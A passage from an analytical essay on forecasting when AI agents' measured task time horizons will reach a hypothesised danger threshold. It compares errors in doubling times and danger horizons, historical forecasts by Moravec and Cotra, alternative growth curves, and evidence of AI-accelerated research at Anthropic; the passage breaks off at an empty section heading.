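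Naam's evidence comes from inside two AI companies. In September 2026 OpenAI published its agents' monthly success rates for January to July on research tasks of different lengths, and it extended the series in November. Google DeepMind released a similar chart for a single period with its Gemini Argon model. According to Naam, agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible assignments and for faults in the agents' tools.

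Naam compares these figures with horizons inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score of AI ability on which five points correspond to about one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. The inferred horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. By the same standard, the horizons in the original AI 2027 scenario, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, are more than 100 times too long. An expert in a particular field can be up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers METR timed, which could account for part of the gap but still leaves a factor of three or four for the two companies.

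If the 33-fold gap were constant, it would delay the predicted date by 20 months at a four-month doubling time and by 35 months at a seven-month one. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either the METR trend or AI 2027 predicted. Suppose test horizons double every four months and horizons on real research double once a year. In one year the gap grows from 33-fold to 132-fold. Getting from 16 minutes to 167 hours takes 9.3 doublings, which is about three years at the test rate and more than nine at the real-research rate.

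The evidence that the gap exists is stronger than the evidence that it is widening. Four months allows only one doubling at the faster rate and little more than half a doubling at the slower one, so slow growth is hard to distinguish from noise. OpenAI also changed its methodology for the November update. Researchers may give better agents harder assignments, which would hold down the success rate on assignments of a given length even as the agents improve.

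The size of the gap also depends on the success rate. OpenAI's 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of roughly two and a half hours. The 40 hours in the standard example is about 16 times as long, so the gap at 50% success is about half the gap Naam finds at 80%.

METR's results on messier tasks suggest the gap could stay constant. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work harder than a test, such as limited resources, novelty and an environment that changes during the task. Among tasks of equal length, agents did worse on the messier ones. But their performance on messier tasks improved at a similar rate to their performance on tidier ones, with no sign of a plateau. If real work follows the same pattern, messiness delays the crossing date by a fixed number of months.

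This reply is limited because METR's messier tasks still had automatic scoring and the models date from early 2025 or before. Kwa and colleagues do not rule out meaningfully slower progress on the work needed to automate a software engineer's job. Naam's data are more recent and come from that kind of work. If the danger is that AI systems take over AI research, a delay of 20 to 35 months is therefore a reasonable starting point, though it could be much longer. For an attack made up of well-defined programming tasks, METR's own horizons are probably the better guide.

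### Moravec's forecast

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, used the same kind of arithmetic in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He began with the retina, which detects about a million edges and movements ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave him a threshold of 100 million MIPS. Computer capacity doubled every two years after the Second World War, and about every year in the late 1990s. He concluded that home computers would reach the threshold before 2030.

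Moravec's threshold rose tenfold without much effect on the predicted date. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls first scaling up from the retina by number of neurons, which gave 10 trillion operations a second. He expected a $10,000 computer to reach that speed by about 2020 or 2030. Scaling by volume instead gave the 100 trillion in the 1998 paper. With doubling times of one to two years, a tenfold increase should have delayed the date by 3.3 to 6.6 years, but computing power had begun to grow faster, and the forecast stayed near 2030.

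Scott Alexander's essay *Biological Anchors*, on Astral Codex Ten, describes Moravec's earlier forecast as human-level AI by 2010. That is harsher than Moravec's own account. In his 1998 paper, Moravec expected supercomputers to be powerful enough about a decade later, but argued that nobody would tie up such an expensive machine to imitate one person. Alexander says the hardware arrived in 2008, two years early. Moravec had estimated that the brain performs 10 trillion operations a second, while a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, used an estimate 100 times higher. Alexander writes that the difference "only delays things a few years". A factor of 100 is 6.6 doublings, which would take between seven and thirteen years at Moravec's doubling times.

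The larger mistake was to assume that creating a human-level program takes no more computing power than running one. Modern AI systems have to be trained first, which takes far more computation. Cotra estimated that a human-level system might need 10^16 operations a second to run but about 10^33 operations to train. When Alexander wrote his essay in 2022, a Japanese supercomputer could already do 10^17 operations a second, ten times Cotra's estimate for running such a system. Training one on that machine would have taken about 300 million years.

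Using a danger horizon to predict the date means assuming that agents become dangerous by completing longer software tasks. That assumption could be wrong. If the main obstacle is judgment, or access to a laboratory, a forecaster can get the trend right and the threshold within a factor of ten and still get the date badly wrong.

Alexander's own example is a Victorian scientist who wants to know when ships will travel through space. The Moon travels through space, so he assumes a spaceship must be as big as the Moon, which he thinks is 350 kilometres wide. The largest ship of 1858 is about 200 metres long, and ships double in length about every 18 years. Reaching 350 kilometres would take 10.8 doublings, so he predicts the first spaceship in 2052. The Moon is actually about ten times as wide as he thinks. Correcting that error would move his forecast to 2112, but the forecast would still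 be based on the size of ships rather than on any knowledge of rockets.

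## Allowing for an uncertain doubling time

Even if task length is the right thing to extrapolate, a forecaster can get the growth rate wrong. An error in the danger horizon adds or removes a fixed number of doublings, while an error in the doubling time changes how long every doubling takes. If each doubling takes a month longer than expected, a crossing two doublings away comes two months late, and a crossing eight doublings away comes eight months late:

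**shift in months = error in doubling time × doublings remaining**

### METR's comparison

Kwa and colleagues compare errors in the doubling time with errors in the horizon in an appendix. In their o1 example, reaching a horizon of one work month takes eight doublings of 218 days each, or 4.8 years. If the doubling time were twice as long, it would take another 4.8 years. If o1's horizon were half as long, it would take a ninth doubling, which would add only 0.6 years. A twofold error in the doubling time therefore moves the date eight times as far as a twofold error in the horizon.

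For an error in the danger horizon to add 4.8 years, the true danger horizon would have to be 257 times the assumed one. In general, multiplying the doubling time by f has the same effect as raising the ratio of the two horizons to the power f:

f × d × log₂(D / H) = d × log₂((D / H)^f)

In the standard example the ratio is 4.175, and its square is 17.4. Doubling the doubling time therefore delays the crossing only as much as making the danger horizon 4.2 times as long would.

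METR's comparison applies the same factor of error to both quantities, but forecasters know the doubling time far better than the danger horizon. The 95% interval around the paper's 207-day estimate is about 19% either way. Over the eight doublings between o1 and the danger horizon, a 19% error in a 218-day doubling time moves the predicted date by 11 months, while a tenfold error in the danger horizon moves it by two years. The danger horizon was therefore still the larger source of error for anyone who trusted the interval. However, later estimates of the doubling time fall well outside that interval.

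### The break-even point

A wider range for the doubling time is four to seven months. Mistaking one for the other costs 3 months per doubling. A tenfold error in the danger horizon costs 13.3 months if the doubling time is four months, so the two mistakes cost the same when

3 × doublings remaining = 13.3

which gives 4.4 doublings. If the doubling time is seven months, the tenfold error costs 23.3 months and the break-even point is 7.8 doublings. With more doublings than that remaining, the doubling time matters more. With fewer, the danger horizon does.

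The next table shows how the balance changed as models improved, with the danger horizon fixed at a work month. It uses METR's estimate of about 12 hours as the horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026.

| Starting point | Doublings to a work month | Cost of confusing 4 months with 7 |
|---|---|---|
| o1, 39 minutes | 8.0 | 24.0 months |
| o3, 110 minutes | 6.5 | 19.5 months |
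| Claude Opus 4.5, 4 hours 49 minutes | 5.1 | 15.3 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 12 hours | 3.8 | 11.4 months |
| Standard example, 40 hours | 2.06 | 6.2 months |

A tenfold error in the danger horizon moves the predicted date by between 13.3 and 23.3 months in every row. At o1's level, the doubling time mattered slightly more than the danger horizon. For o3 and Opus 4.5, which of the two matters more depends on which doubling time is correct. From Opus 4.6 onwards, the danger horizon matters more, and in the standard example a tenfold error moves the date two to four times as far as confusing the two doubling times does.

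This balance depends on the assumed danger horizon. If it is 1,670 hours, 5.38 doublings remain, and a doubling time of seven months instead of four moves the predicted date back by 16.1 months. That shift is between those that a tenfold error in the horizon would cause at those two doubling times.

The errors also compound when both are in the same direction. In the standard example, a doubling time of four months and a danger horizon of 167 hours give a wait of 8.2 months. Changing only the doubling time to seven months adds 6.2 months, and changing only the danger horizon to 1,670 hours adds 13.3. Changing both adds 29.4 months, which is 10 months more than the sum of the two separate increases, because each of the 3.3 additional doublings also takes three months longer.

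### Combining the uncertainties

Most forecasters will be unsure of both quantities at once. Let n be the doublings remaining, and let σ_d and σ_n be the standard deviations, or typical errors, of the doubling time and of n. If the two errors are independent and fairly small, the typical error in the wait, σ_T, is given by

σ_T² ≈ (n × σ_d)² + (d × σ_n)²

This is the first-order variance formula. It is the sum in quadrature from the previous section, with a new term for the doubling time.

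Suppose the doubling time is 5.5 months, give or take 1.5, and the danger horizon is uncertain by a factor of ten, or 3.32 doublings. Treating these ranges as standard deviations, and the current horizon as exact, the standard example gives

√((2.06 × 1.5)² + (5.5 × 3.32)²) = √(3.1² + 18.3²) ≈ 18.5 months

Uncertainty in the doubling time adds little to the total error. If METR could measure the doubling time perfectly, the total would fall only from 18.5 months to 18.3, whereas narrowing the uncertainty in the danger horizon to a factor of three would halve the total to 9.3 months. The doubling time matters more for a model eight doublings short of the danger horizon, as o1 was. It would then contribute 12 months, and the total would be 21.9.

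A forecaster who assumes a doubling time of 5.5 months can be wrong by at most 1.5 months within this range, rather than 3, so the break-even point is further away, at 12.2 doublings. At medium distances, whether an error in the danger horizon matters more than an error in the doubling time therefore depends on how far off the assumed doubling time might be.

The formula leaves out the compounding of the two errors, which adds a further term, (σ_d × σ_n)², when the errors are independent. Including this term raises the total from 18.5 months to 19.2, a bigger increase than the uncertainty in the doubling time produces on its own.

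It also assumes independence, but errors in the current horizon tend to come with errors in the doubling time. Suppose METR's tasks make the newest models' horizons look twice as long as they are, but measure the models of two years ago correctly. The true frontier horizon is then 20 hours instead of 40, so there are 3.06 doublings to go. The horizon also doubled five times in those two years instead of six, so the doubling time is 4.8 months instead of four. The wait becomes 14.7 months instead of 8.2, whereas correcting only the current horizon would have given 12.2. Including this effect adds 2 × n × d × Cov(d, n) to the right-hand side, where Cov is the covariance, which measures how much the two errors vary together.

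### Estimates of the doubling time

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 update fitted separate trends to models released since 2019, since 2023 and since 2024. The table shows what each estimate of the doubling time implies for the standard example. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated the doubling time for METR's 80% horizon. The last row uses the rate on METR's earlier plot, as Newsroom America reports it.

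| Data | Doubling time | Wait in the standard example | Shift from a tenfold error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks, 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 14.0 months | 22.6 months |
| Time Horizon 1.1, since 2019 | 196.5 days | 13.3 months | 21.4 months |
| Time Horizon 1.1, since 2023 | 130.8 days | 8.9 months | 14.3 months |
| Time Horizon 1.1, since 2024 | 88.6 days | 6.0 months | 9.7 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | 4.2 months | 8.7 months | 14.0 months |
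| METR's plot before November 2026 | about 4 months | 8.2 months | 13.3 months |

The 95% confidence interval for the 207-day doubling time translates into a wait of 11.2 to 16.3 months. Estimates based only on models released since 2023 or since 2024 give waits well below that range. The interval covers random noise around one trend line and assumes that line is the right one. It doesn't account for the possibility that the models of 2019 are no longer relevant to forecasting the models of 2027.

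The simplest explanation for the differences is that progress sped up. Kwa and colleagues suggest that growth since 2024 may come from training models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from whether it succeeds. This training makes models better at long sequences of actions. It could keep the horizon growing quickly, or its gains could stop once developers have made the easy improvements.

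A one-time jump also makes growth look fast over a short window. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that public models alone could support the view that Anthropic's Claude Mythos was such a jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same, but he thinks the results of unreleased models rule this out. The doubling time may even be shrinking. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimates that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models at 1.3 to 3 times its earlier rate.

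### Noise in short windows

Doubling times estimated over short windows are also much more sensitive to an error in a single model's horizon. Lee (2026) writes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice its estimate for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. Taken literally, that is a doubling time of two months. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 66 hours. If GPT-5.2's horizon was exactly six hours, the top of the interval implies a doubling time of 18 days, and the bottom implies that the horizon shrank.

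The same interval has little effect on the doubling time estimated over a long window. Going from GPT-2's 2 seconds in 2019 to Opus 4.6's 12 hours in 2026 took 14.4 doublings, or one every 5.8 months. Moving Opus 4.6 to either end of its interval changes this only to 5.0 or 6.4 months. This average is precise, but it may combine a slow period with a fast one. A shorter window would be more relevant but less precise. Lee concludes that nobody knows whether the acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artifact.

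The tasks differ between estimates as well. In its January update, METR re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models in its earlier data. It left out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 partly because they would have needed large changes to the software that lets models use tools. A trend that starts in 2019 therefore has to combine old measurements of early models with new measurements of recent ones.

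The nearly flat stretch that Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes may also explain some of the speed-up, because a small improvement can move a model across most of it. Trends that begin in 2023 or 2024 include this stretch, since GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes in 2023 and o1's was 39 minutes at the end of 2024. But growth after the stretch was just as fast. From o1 to Opus 4.5, whose horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, the horizon doubled 2.9 times in just under a year, or once every four months. This check is rough because it uses only two models, but it makes it unlikely that the flat stretch explains the whole acceleration.

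### Errors that steepen the trend

Some measurement errors exaggerate the growth in horizons because they affect strong and weak models differently. Until March 2026, METR's curve fit included a penalty on steep curves, which tended to lengthen the 50% horizons of strong models and shorten those of weak ones. When METR removed the penalty, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, and those of earlier models changed less.

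That correction changes the doubling time only slightly. At 88.6 days per doubling, the horizon doubles 8.2 times in two years. If the horizons at the end of the period should be 20% shorter and those at the start are right, the horizon doubled 7.9 times, and the doubling time was 92 days.

Noise in the task lengths could matter more. The same METR analysis finds that 80% of researchers' estimates of task length are within a factor of four of the true length. In noisy data, the largest values are likely to be overestimates, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than METR thinks. Correcting for this might cut frontier horizons by around 30%, and the analysis can't rule out a cut of 60%. Even a 60% cut would lengthen the 88.6-day doubling time only to about 105 days. For the doubling time to be 207 days, METR would have to be overestimating the newest horizons by a factor of 26 relative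 to those from two years earlier.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because Kwa and colleagues based task lengths only on successful human attempts. On longer tasks, people often failed more than half the time. Those who failed might have needed much longer, so the recorded lengths could be too short. If so, METR has underestimated recent models and the pace of improvement. The two biases partly offset each other, but nobody has measured their net effect.

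All these estimates concern tasks with automatic scoring. Naam's figures from inside OpenAI suggest slower growth on real research.

### METR's sensitivity analysis

In 2025 Kwa and colleagues tested how far noise in their data could move the predicted date of a one-month horizon. For each source of noise, they altered the data at random 10,000 times, refitted the trend each time and recorded the date. They resampled the tasks, the agents' attempts or the models, multiplied every task length by a random factor based on how much human times varied, or changed the settings of the statistical fit.

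The central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030. The paper's introduction gives a wider range, ending in mid-2031. The researchers considered the uncertainty fairly small because their data made it unlikely that growth was much slower than one doubling every eight months.

They also extrapolated from the 2024–2025 models alone. This moved the predicted date of the one-month horizon about two years earlier, with half the probability in late 2026 or 2027. They had little confidence in this forecast because it relied on only seven frontier models.

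In the standard example, the crossing date is late July 2027 if the horizon doubles every four months and early February 2028 if it doubles every seven. Both dates are earlier than the start of METR's main 80% interval. The seven-month date is early because the forecast now starts from 40 hours, a level the frontier reached sooner than a seven-month trend predicted. Noise in the 2025 data could hardly have produced an error this large. Kwa and colleagues had warned that most of their uncertainty came from possible changes in the trend and from differences between test tasks and real work, neither of which the analysis included.

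### Testing the forecasts of 2025

We can now check the two doubling times against what happened. In February 2025 the frontier model was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a time horizon of about an hour. Going from one hour to 16 takes four doublings, so the frontier would reach 16 hours in June 2027 if each doubling took seven months, or in June 2026 if each took four.

In March 2026, METR measured an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. According to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, 16 hours was at the upper edge of what METR's tasks could measure.

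| | Predicted date for 16 hours | Error | Predicted horizon in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | June 2027 | 15 months late | 3.6 hours |
| Doubling every 4 months | June 2026 | 3 months late | 9.5 hours |

Four doublings in 13 months is one every 3.25 months, so the seven-month forecast was wrong by 3.75 months per doubling, or 15 months in total. At a four-month doubling time, a tenfold error in the danger horizon moves the predicted date by less than that, 13.3 months. A forecaster in early 2025 who knew the danger horizon exactly but used the long-run trend could therefore have done worse than one who had the right doubling time and a danger horizon ten times too long or too short.

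The seven-month forecast was too slow even allowing for the wide interval for Mythos. If the true horizon was 8.5 hours, the bottom of the interval, the doubling time was 4.2 months. At seven months per doubling, the frontier would not have reached 8.5 hours until December 2026, nine months later than it did. If the true horizon was 55 hours, the top of the interval, the doubling time was 2.2 months.

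The starting point could also be wrong. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon was two hours, the frontier needed only three doublings to reach 16 hours, and the seven-month forecast would have been eight months too late instead of 15. However, METR's errors for different models tend to go in the same direction, and an error that affects both models equally cancels out. A single test over a little more than a year, between two models that each set a record, is a larger problem. It is good evidence against a seven-month doubling time in that period but weaker evidence about the next period.

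### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote Open Philanthropy's 2020 draft report on AI timelines and now works at METR, made a forecast between the two trends. On 14 January 2026, Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra raised her median to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours.

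We can convert these horizons into doubling times. Opus 4.5 came out in late November 2025, about 13 months before the end of 2026. Growing from five hours to 24 in that time requires doubling every 5.8 months. Reaching 15 hours requires doubling every 8.3 months, and reaching 40 hours requires doubling every 4.4 months. Cotra's range of doubling times for a single year was therefore slightly wider than the gap between the four-month and seven-month trends.

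By early March, Cotra thought her forecast was much too low. METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. She did not take that figure literally because it was based on so few long tasks. She gave more weight to how the model did on those tasks. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 tasks that METR estimated would take humans more than eight hours, at least some of the time. With ten months left, she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of the year.

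Benjamin Todd's estimate of a 30-to-40-hour horizon for November 2026 suggests she was right to revise. Growth from five hours to that range in 12 months means a doubling time of 4.0 to 4.6 months. However, his estimate is inferred, which makes it weaker evidence than a measured horizon.

For the standard example, four months is therefore the better central guess on METR's kind of task, and seven is a reasonable slow case. The difference between them will matter less as the frontier advances. Once the frontier reaches 80 hours, only 1.06 doublings will remain, and the gap between the two forecasts will have shrunk from 6.2 months to 3.2. A tenfold error in the danger horizon will still move the predicted date by as much as it does now.

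### Kokotajlo's revised threshold

When Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project updated his forecast in April 2026, he cut the time horizon it requires from three years to one. If the horizon doubles steadily, the lower threshold is reached log₂ 3, or 1.6, doublings sooner, which is about six months at a four-month doubling time and 11 months at a seven-month one. Other changes to the forecast accounted for the rest of the shift in his dates.

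With a threshold this high, even a small change in the doubling time matters. Going from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to a work year of 2,000 hours takes 7.4 doublings, so shortening each doubling by half a month brings the predicted date forward by 3.7 months. Shortening each by a month brings it forward by 7.4 months, which is more than Kokotajlo, assuming a four-month doubling time, gained by cutting his threshold to a third.

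## When growth is not exponential

The formulas so far assume a constant doubling time. If the doubling time changes as the horizon grows, a tenfold error in the danger horizon no longer moves the crossing date by a fixed number of months. The shift then also depends on where the danger horizon lies on the growth curve.

### Three other growth curves

Growth is *superexponential* if each doubling takes less time than the one before, and *subexponential* if each takes more. Let d be the length of the first doubling in months, and let r be the length of each doubling as a fraction of the previous one. Then n doublings take d × (1 + r + r² + … + r^(n−1)) months, which adds up to

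months to crossing = d × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

Here n is the number of doublings remaining, which can be a fraction. The formula works for any r except 1, which gives ordinary exponential growth.

Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one is 10% shorter, so r is 0.9. In the standard example, the frontier reaches 167 hours after 7.8 months and 1,670 hours after 17.3. A tenfold error in the danger horizon therefore moves the date by 9.5 months, compared with 13.3 under exponential growth. As the number of doublings, n, increases, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero, so the total time stays below 4 / 0.1 = 40 months. On this curve the frontier passes every horizon, however long, by March 2030.

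If each doubling instead takes 10% longer than the last, r is 1.1 and the two waits are 8.7 and 26.8 months, a shift of 18.1 months. The frontier still eventually reaches any given horizon.

The third possibility is a ceiling. *Logistic* growth looks exponential at first and flattens as it approaches a maximum, K. What doubles steadily on a logistic curve is the ratio of the horizon to the room left below the ceiling, h / (K − h). The wait is therefore

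months to crossing = d × log₂[ D × (K − H) / (H × (K − D)) ]

where d is the doubling time far below the ceiling. With a ceiling of 2,000 hours, about a work year, the frontier reaches 167 hours after 8.6 months and 1,670 hours after 31.8, a shift of 23.2 months. It never reaches a danger horizon of 2,000 hours or more.

| Growth from 40 hours | Wait for 167 hours | Wait for 1,670 hours | Shift from a tenfold error |
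|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 7.8 months | 17.3 months | 9.5 months |
| Exponential | 8.2 months | 21.5 months | 13.3 months |
| Each doubling 10% longer | 8.7 months | 26.8 months | 18.1 months |
| Ceiling at 2,000 hours | 8.6 months | 31.8 months | 23.2 months |

The choice of curve barely affects the date for 167 hours, which falls between mid-July and mid-August 2027 in every row, because a 10% change per doubling adds up to little over two doublings. The dates for 1,670 hours range from the end of April 2028 to July 2029.

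Each further factor of ten in the danger horizon no longer shifts the date by the same amount either. Another factor of ten, to 16,700 hours, would delay the date by only another 6.7 months on the speeding-up curve, but by another 24.9 months on the slowing-down curve. If growth has a ceiling, the shift depends on how close the danger horizon is to that ceiling. Lowering the ceiling from 2,000 hours to 1,700 increases the shift from 23.2 months to 36, while raising it to 20,000 reduces the shift to 13.7, almost the exponential figure.

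### The infinite-horizon argument

An AI system that could do any task a human can do, however long, would have an infinite time horizon, because its success rate would never fall to 50%. Steady exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if developers ever build such a system, horizons must have grown faster than exponentially at some point before then. Thomas Kwa, first author on METR's 2025 paper, calls this a good argument in his note for METR and concludes that growth will eventually become superexponential.

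Someone who can manage a two-month project probably needs few new skills to manage a four-month one, whereas going from a one-minute task to a one-hour task requires planning, checking and recovering from mistakes. If the same is true of AI agents, later doublings of their time horizon should be easier, and growth could be faster than exponential.

But the argument gives no date for the change. If doubling times start to shorten only above 1,670 hours, neither crossing date in the standard example moves. The argument also assumes that a fully general system will arrive, which someone who expects a ceiling would deny.

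Faster-than-exponential growth doesn't always make the horizon infinite by a fixed date, either. The 40-month limit exists because each doubling takes a constant percentage less time than the one before. If that percentage falls with each doubling, the total time can grow without limit, and the horizon then stays finite at every date.

Extrapolating growth to infinity has gone wrong before. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a superexponential curve to two thousand years of world population (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *The Singularity Has a Distribution*). The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, a week before the starting date of the standard example, but the world's population is still finite.

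### AI that speeds up AI research

Growth could also speed up because AI systems help to build their successors, and better systems do more of the research. The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is partly subjective, and METR would not be surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Its staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae. They had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of computing power and research efficiency, internal surveys and about 15 interviews.

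The main published measurement is the growth of Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the index has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 gave a figure of 1.7. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released.

METR attributes roughly 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists human researchers instead of making discoveries on its own. In informal polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers and because making each person faster does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

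Kwa (2026) uses the amount of code researchers produce to estimate how coding agents affect their research output. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, but if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models imply that coding agents more than doubled each researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

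Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company redacted the details because they are commercially sensitive and because publishing them could show other developers how to go faster. METR was still free to publish its overall conclusions about risk and to disclose which findings depended on redacted material.

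The study also tracks a capability index, not time horizons. If five index points still correspond to one doubling of the horizon, an index growing 1.9 times as fast means the horizon doubles 1.9 times as fast. A seven-month doubling time would become 3.7 months, and the four months in the standard example would already include the acceleration. A four-month doubling time would become 2.1 months, so the frontier would reach 167 hours in 4.3 months and a tenfold error would shift the date by 7.0 months. Nobody has measured the horizons of the unreleased models on tasks long enough to tell which doubling time is closer to the truth.

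METR also cautions that the index may overstate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. It adds that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

Even if the pace did double, it may not keep rising. If the doubling time drops once and then stays constant, the line on a logarithmic chart becomes steeper but is still straight after the change. In the speeding-up example, by contrast, the doubling time falls from four months to two over 20 months and then keeps falling. METR thinks there is a significant risk of further acceleration because it saw no major bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns.

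### How much is due to spending?

Economists have a simpler explanation for faster progress: AI companies are spending more on it. In standard models of research, progress depends on both the amount of research labour and its productivity. A company can therefore speed up by hiring more researchers and buying more computing power for experiments, even if its AI systems contribute nothing.

METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025. It is confident that training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not start growing faster. That rules out spending on training compute as the explanation, but not a larger staff or more computing power for experiments.

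Spending on AI agents complicates the division further. In September, OpenAI reported that its research organisation was running agents for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Li and colleagues note the warning in OpenAI's report that an increase in computing power makes the agents' effect hard to isolate. An agent's work counts as a contribution by AI, but the company also has to pay for the computers it runs on, so the same speed-up can be due to both AI and spending.

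The crossing date depends on whether the acceleration sustains itself. If progress is speeding up mainly because budgets are growing, the doubling time will stop shrinking when companies can no longer increase spending so quickly. If better AI makes each dollar of research more productive, the doubling time could keep shrinking on a flat budget. The evidence METR was able to publish favours a large role for AI, but it can't establish that the acceleration would continue without more money.

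### Why growth might slow down

Computing power is the most obvious limit, because training and experiments need chips, electricity and data centres, whose supply can't grow exponentially forever. METR found no evidence that limits on computing power, data or algorithms would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study. In the standard example, the frontier reaches 167 hours within those 12 months on all four growth curves, but doesn't reach 1,670 hours in that time on any of them. A limit could therefore come too late to affect the assumed crossing date but still greatly increase how far a tenfold error moves the predicted date.

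Progress could also return to its earlier pace if the easy gains from reinforcement learning run out. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's January update, puts the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. It includes a scenario in which the doubling time returns to seven months by the end of 2026.

In the standard example, if the doubling time rose from four months to seven at the end of 2026, the 167-hour crossing would move from late July 2027 to the beginning of January 2028. A tenfold error in the danger horizon would then move the predicted date by 23.3 months, because all the extra doublings would happen at the slower rate. Benjamin Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours suggests this slowdown had not happened by November.

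Governments or companies could also slow progress deliberately. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump opposed it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR, which was then a month into its assessment, still found that Anthropic's pace in October was about twice the historical rate.

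A complete pause changes the effect of a tenfold error only if it falls between the two crossing dates. If development stops for six months before the frontier reaches 167 hours, both dates move six months later and remain 13.3 months apart. If it stops after 167 hours but before 1,670, only the second date moves, and the gap grows to 19.3 months. An agreement to halve the pace of development would double the doubling time, and so double the 13.3-month gap.

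### What METR's data can settle

The past trend doesn't settle which curve is right. The author of *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reanalysed METR's results with a model that gives every task its own difficulty and every AI model its own ability. Ability over time could follow any of four curves:

- a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon
- a quadratic, which bends upwards and gives superexponential growth
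- a power law, which can bend either way
- an S-shaped curve with a ceiling

All four curves fitted the data about equally well. The table gives the average predicted dates for reaching 50% horizons of one month and 125 years. It omits the S-shaped curve, which almost never reached either horizon.

| Curve | One month | 95% interval | 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 | July 2032 |
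| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 | December 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 | June 2030 |

The forecasts begin from models released by the end of 2025, so the gaps between the curves are more useful here than the dates. The straight line and the quadratic give similar values for the past but diverge further into the future. Their predicted dates differ by ten months for a danger horizon of one month and by 31 months for a horizon of 125 years.

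The table also shows roughly how far a tenfold error in the danger horizon moves the predicted date when the growth curve is fitted to data. A horizon of 125 years is 1,500 times as long as a horizon of one month, or 3.2 factors of ten. Dividing the time between the dates predicted for these two horizons by 3.2 gives an average of about 14 months per factor of ten for the straight line, nine for the power law and eight for the quadratic. The last two are close to the 9.5 months in the speeding-up example.

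The author also compared two definitions of the 80% horizon. One uses a task of average difficulty for its length. The other uses a task picked at random, which gives a horizon about a tenth as long, or less. Switching from the first to the second delays the one-month crossing by 20 months on the straight line, 14 on the power law and 11 on the quadratic. In the comments, METR researchers disputed the size of the gap between the two definitions, but it moves the date less on the curves that bend upwards.

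One METR researcher suggested that including data back to GPT-2 would favour a straight line or a power law that bends slightly upwards. When the author added the older models, the four curves still fitted about equally well, although none fitted the change of pace around 2024 smoothly. The author also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date, but the data provided no information about that date, so the estimate stayed where the author's initial assumptions had put it.

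### The AI Futures growth parameter

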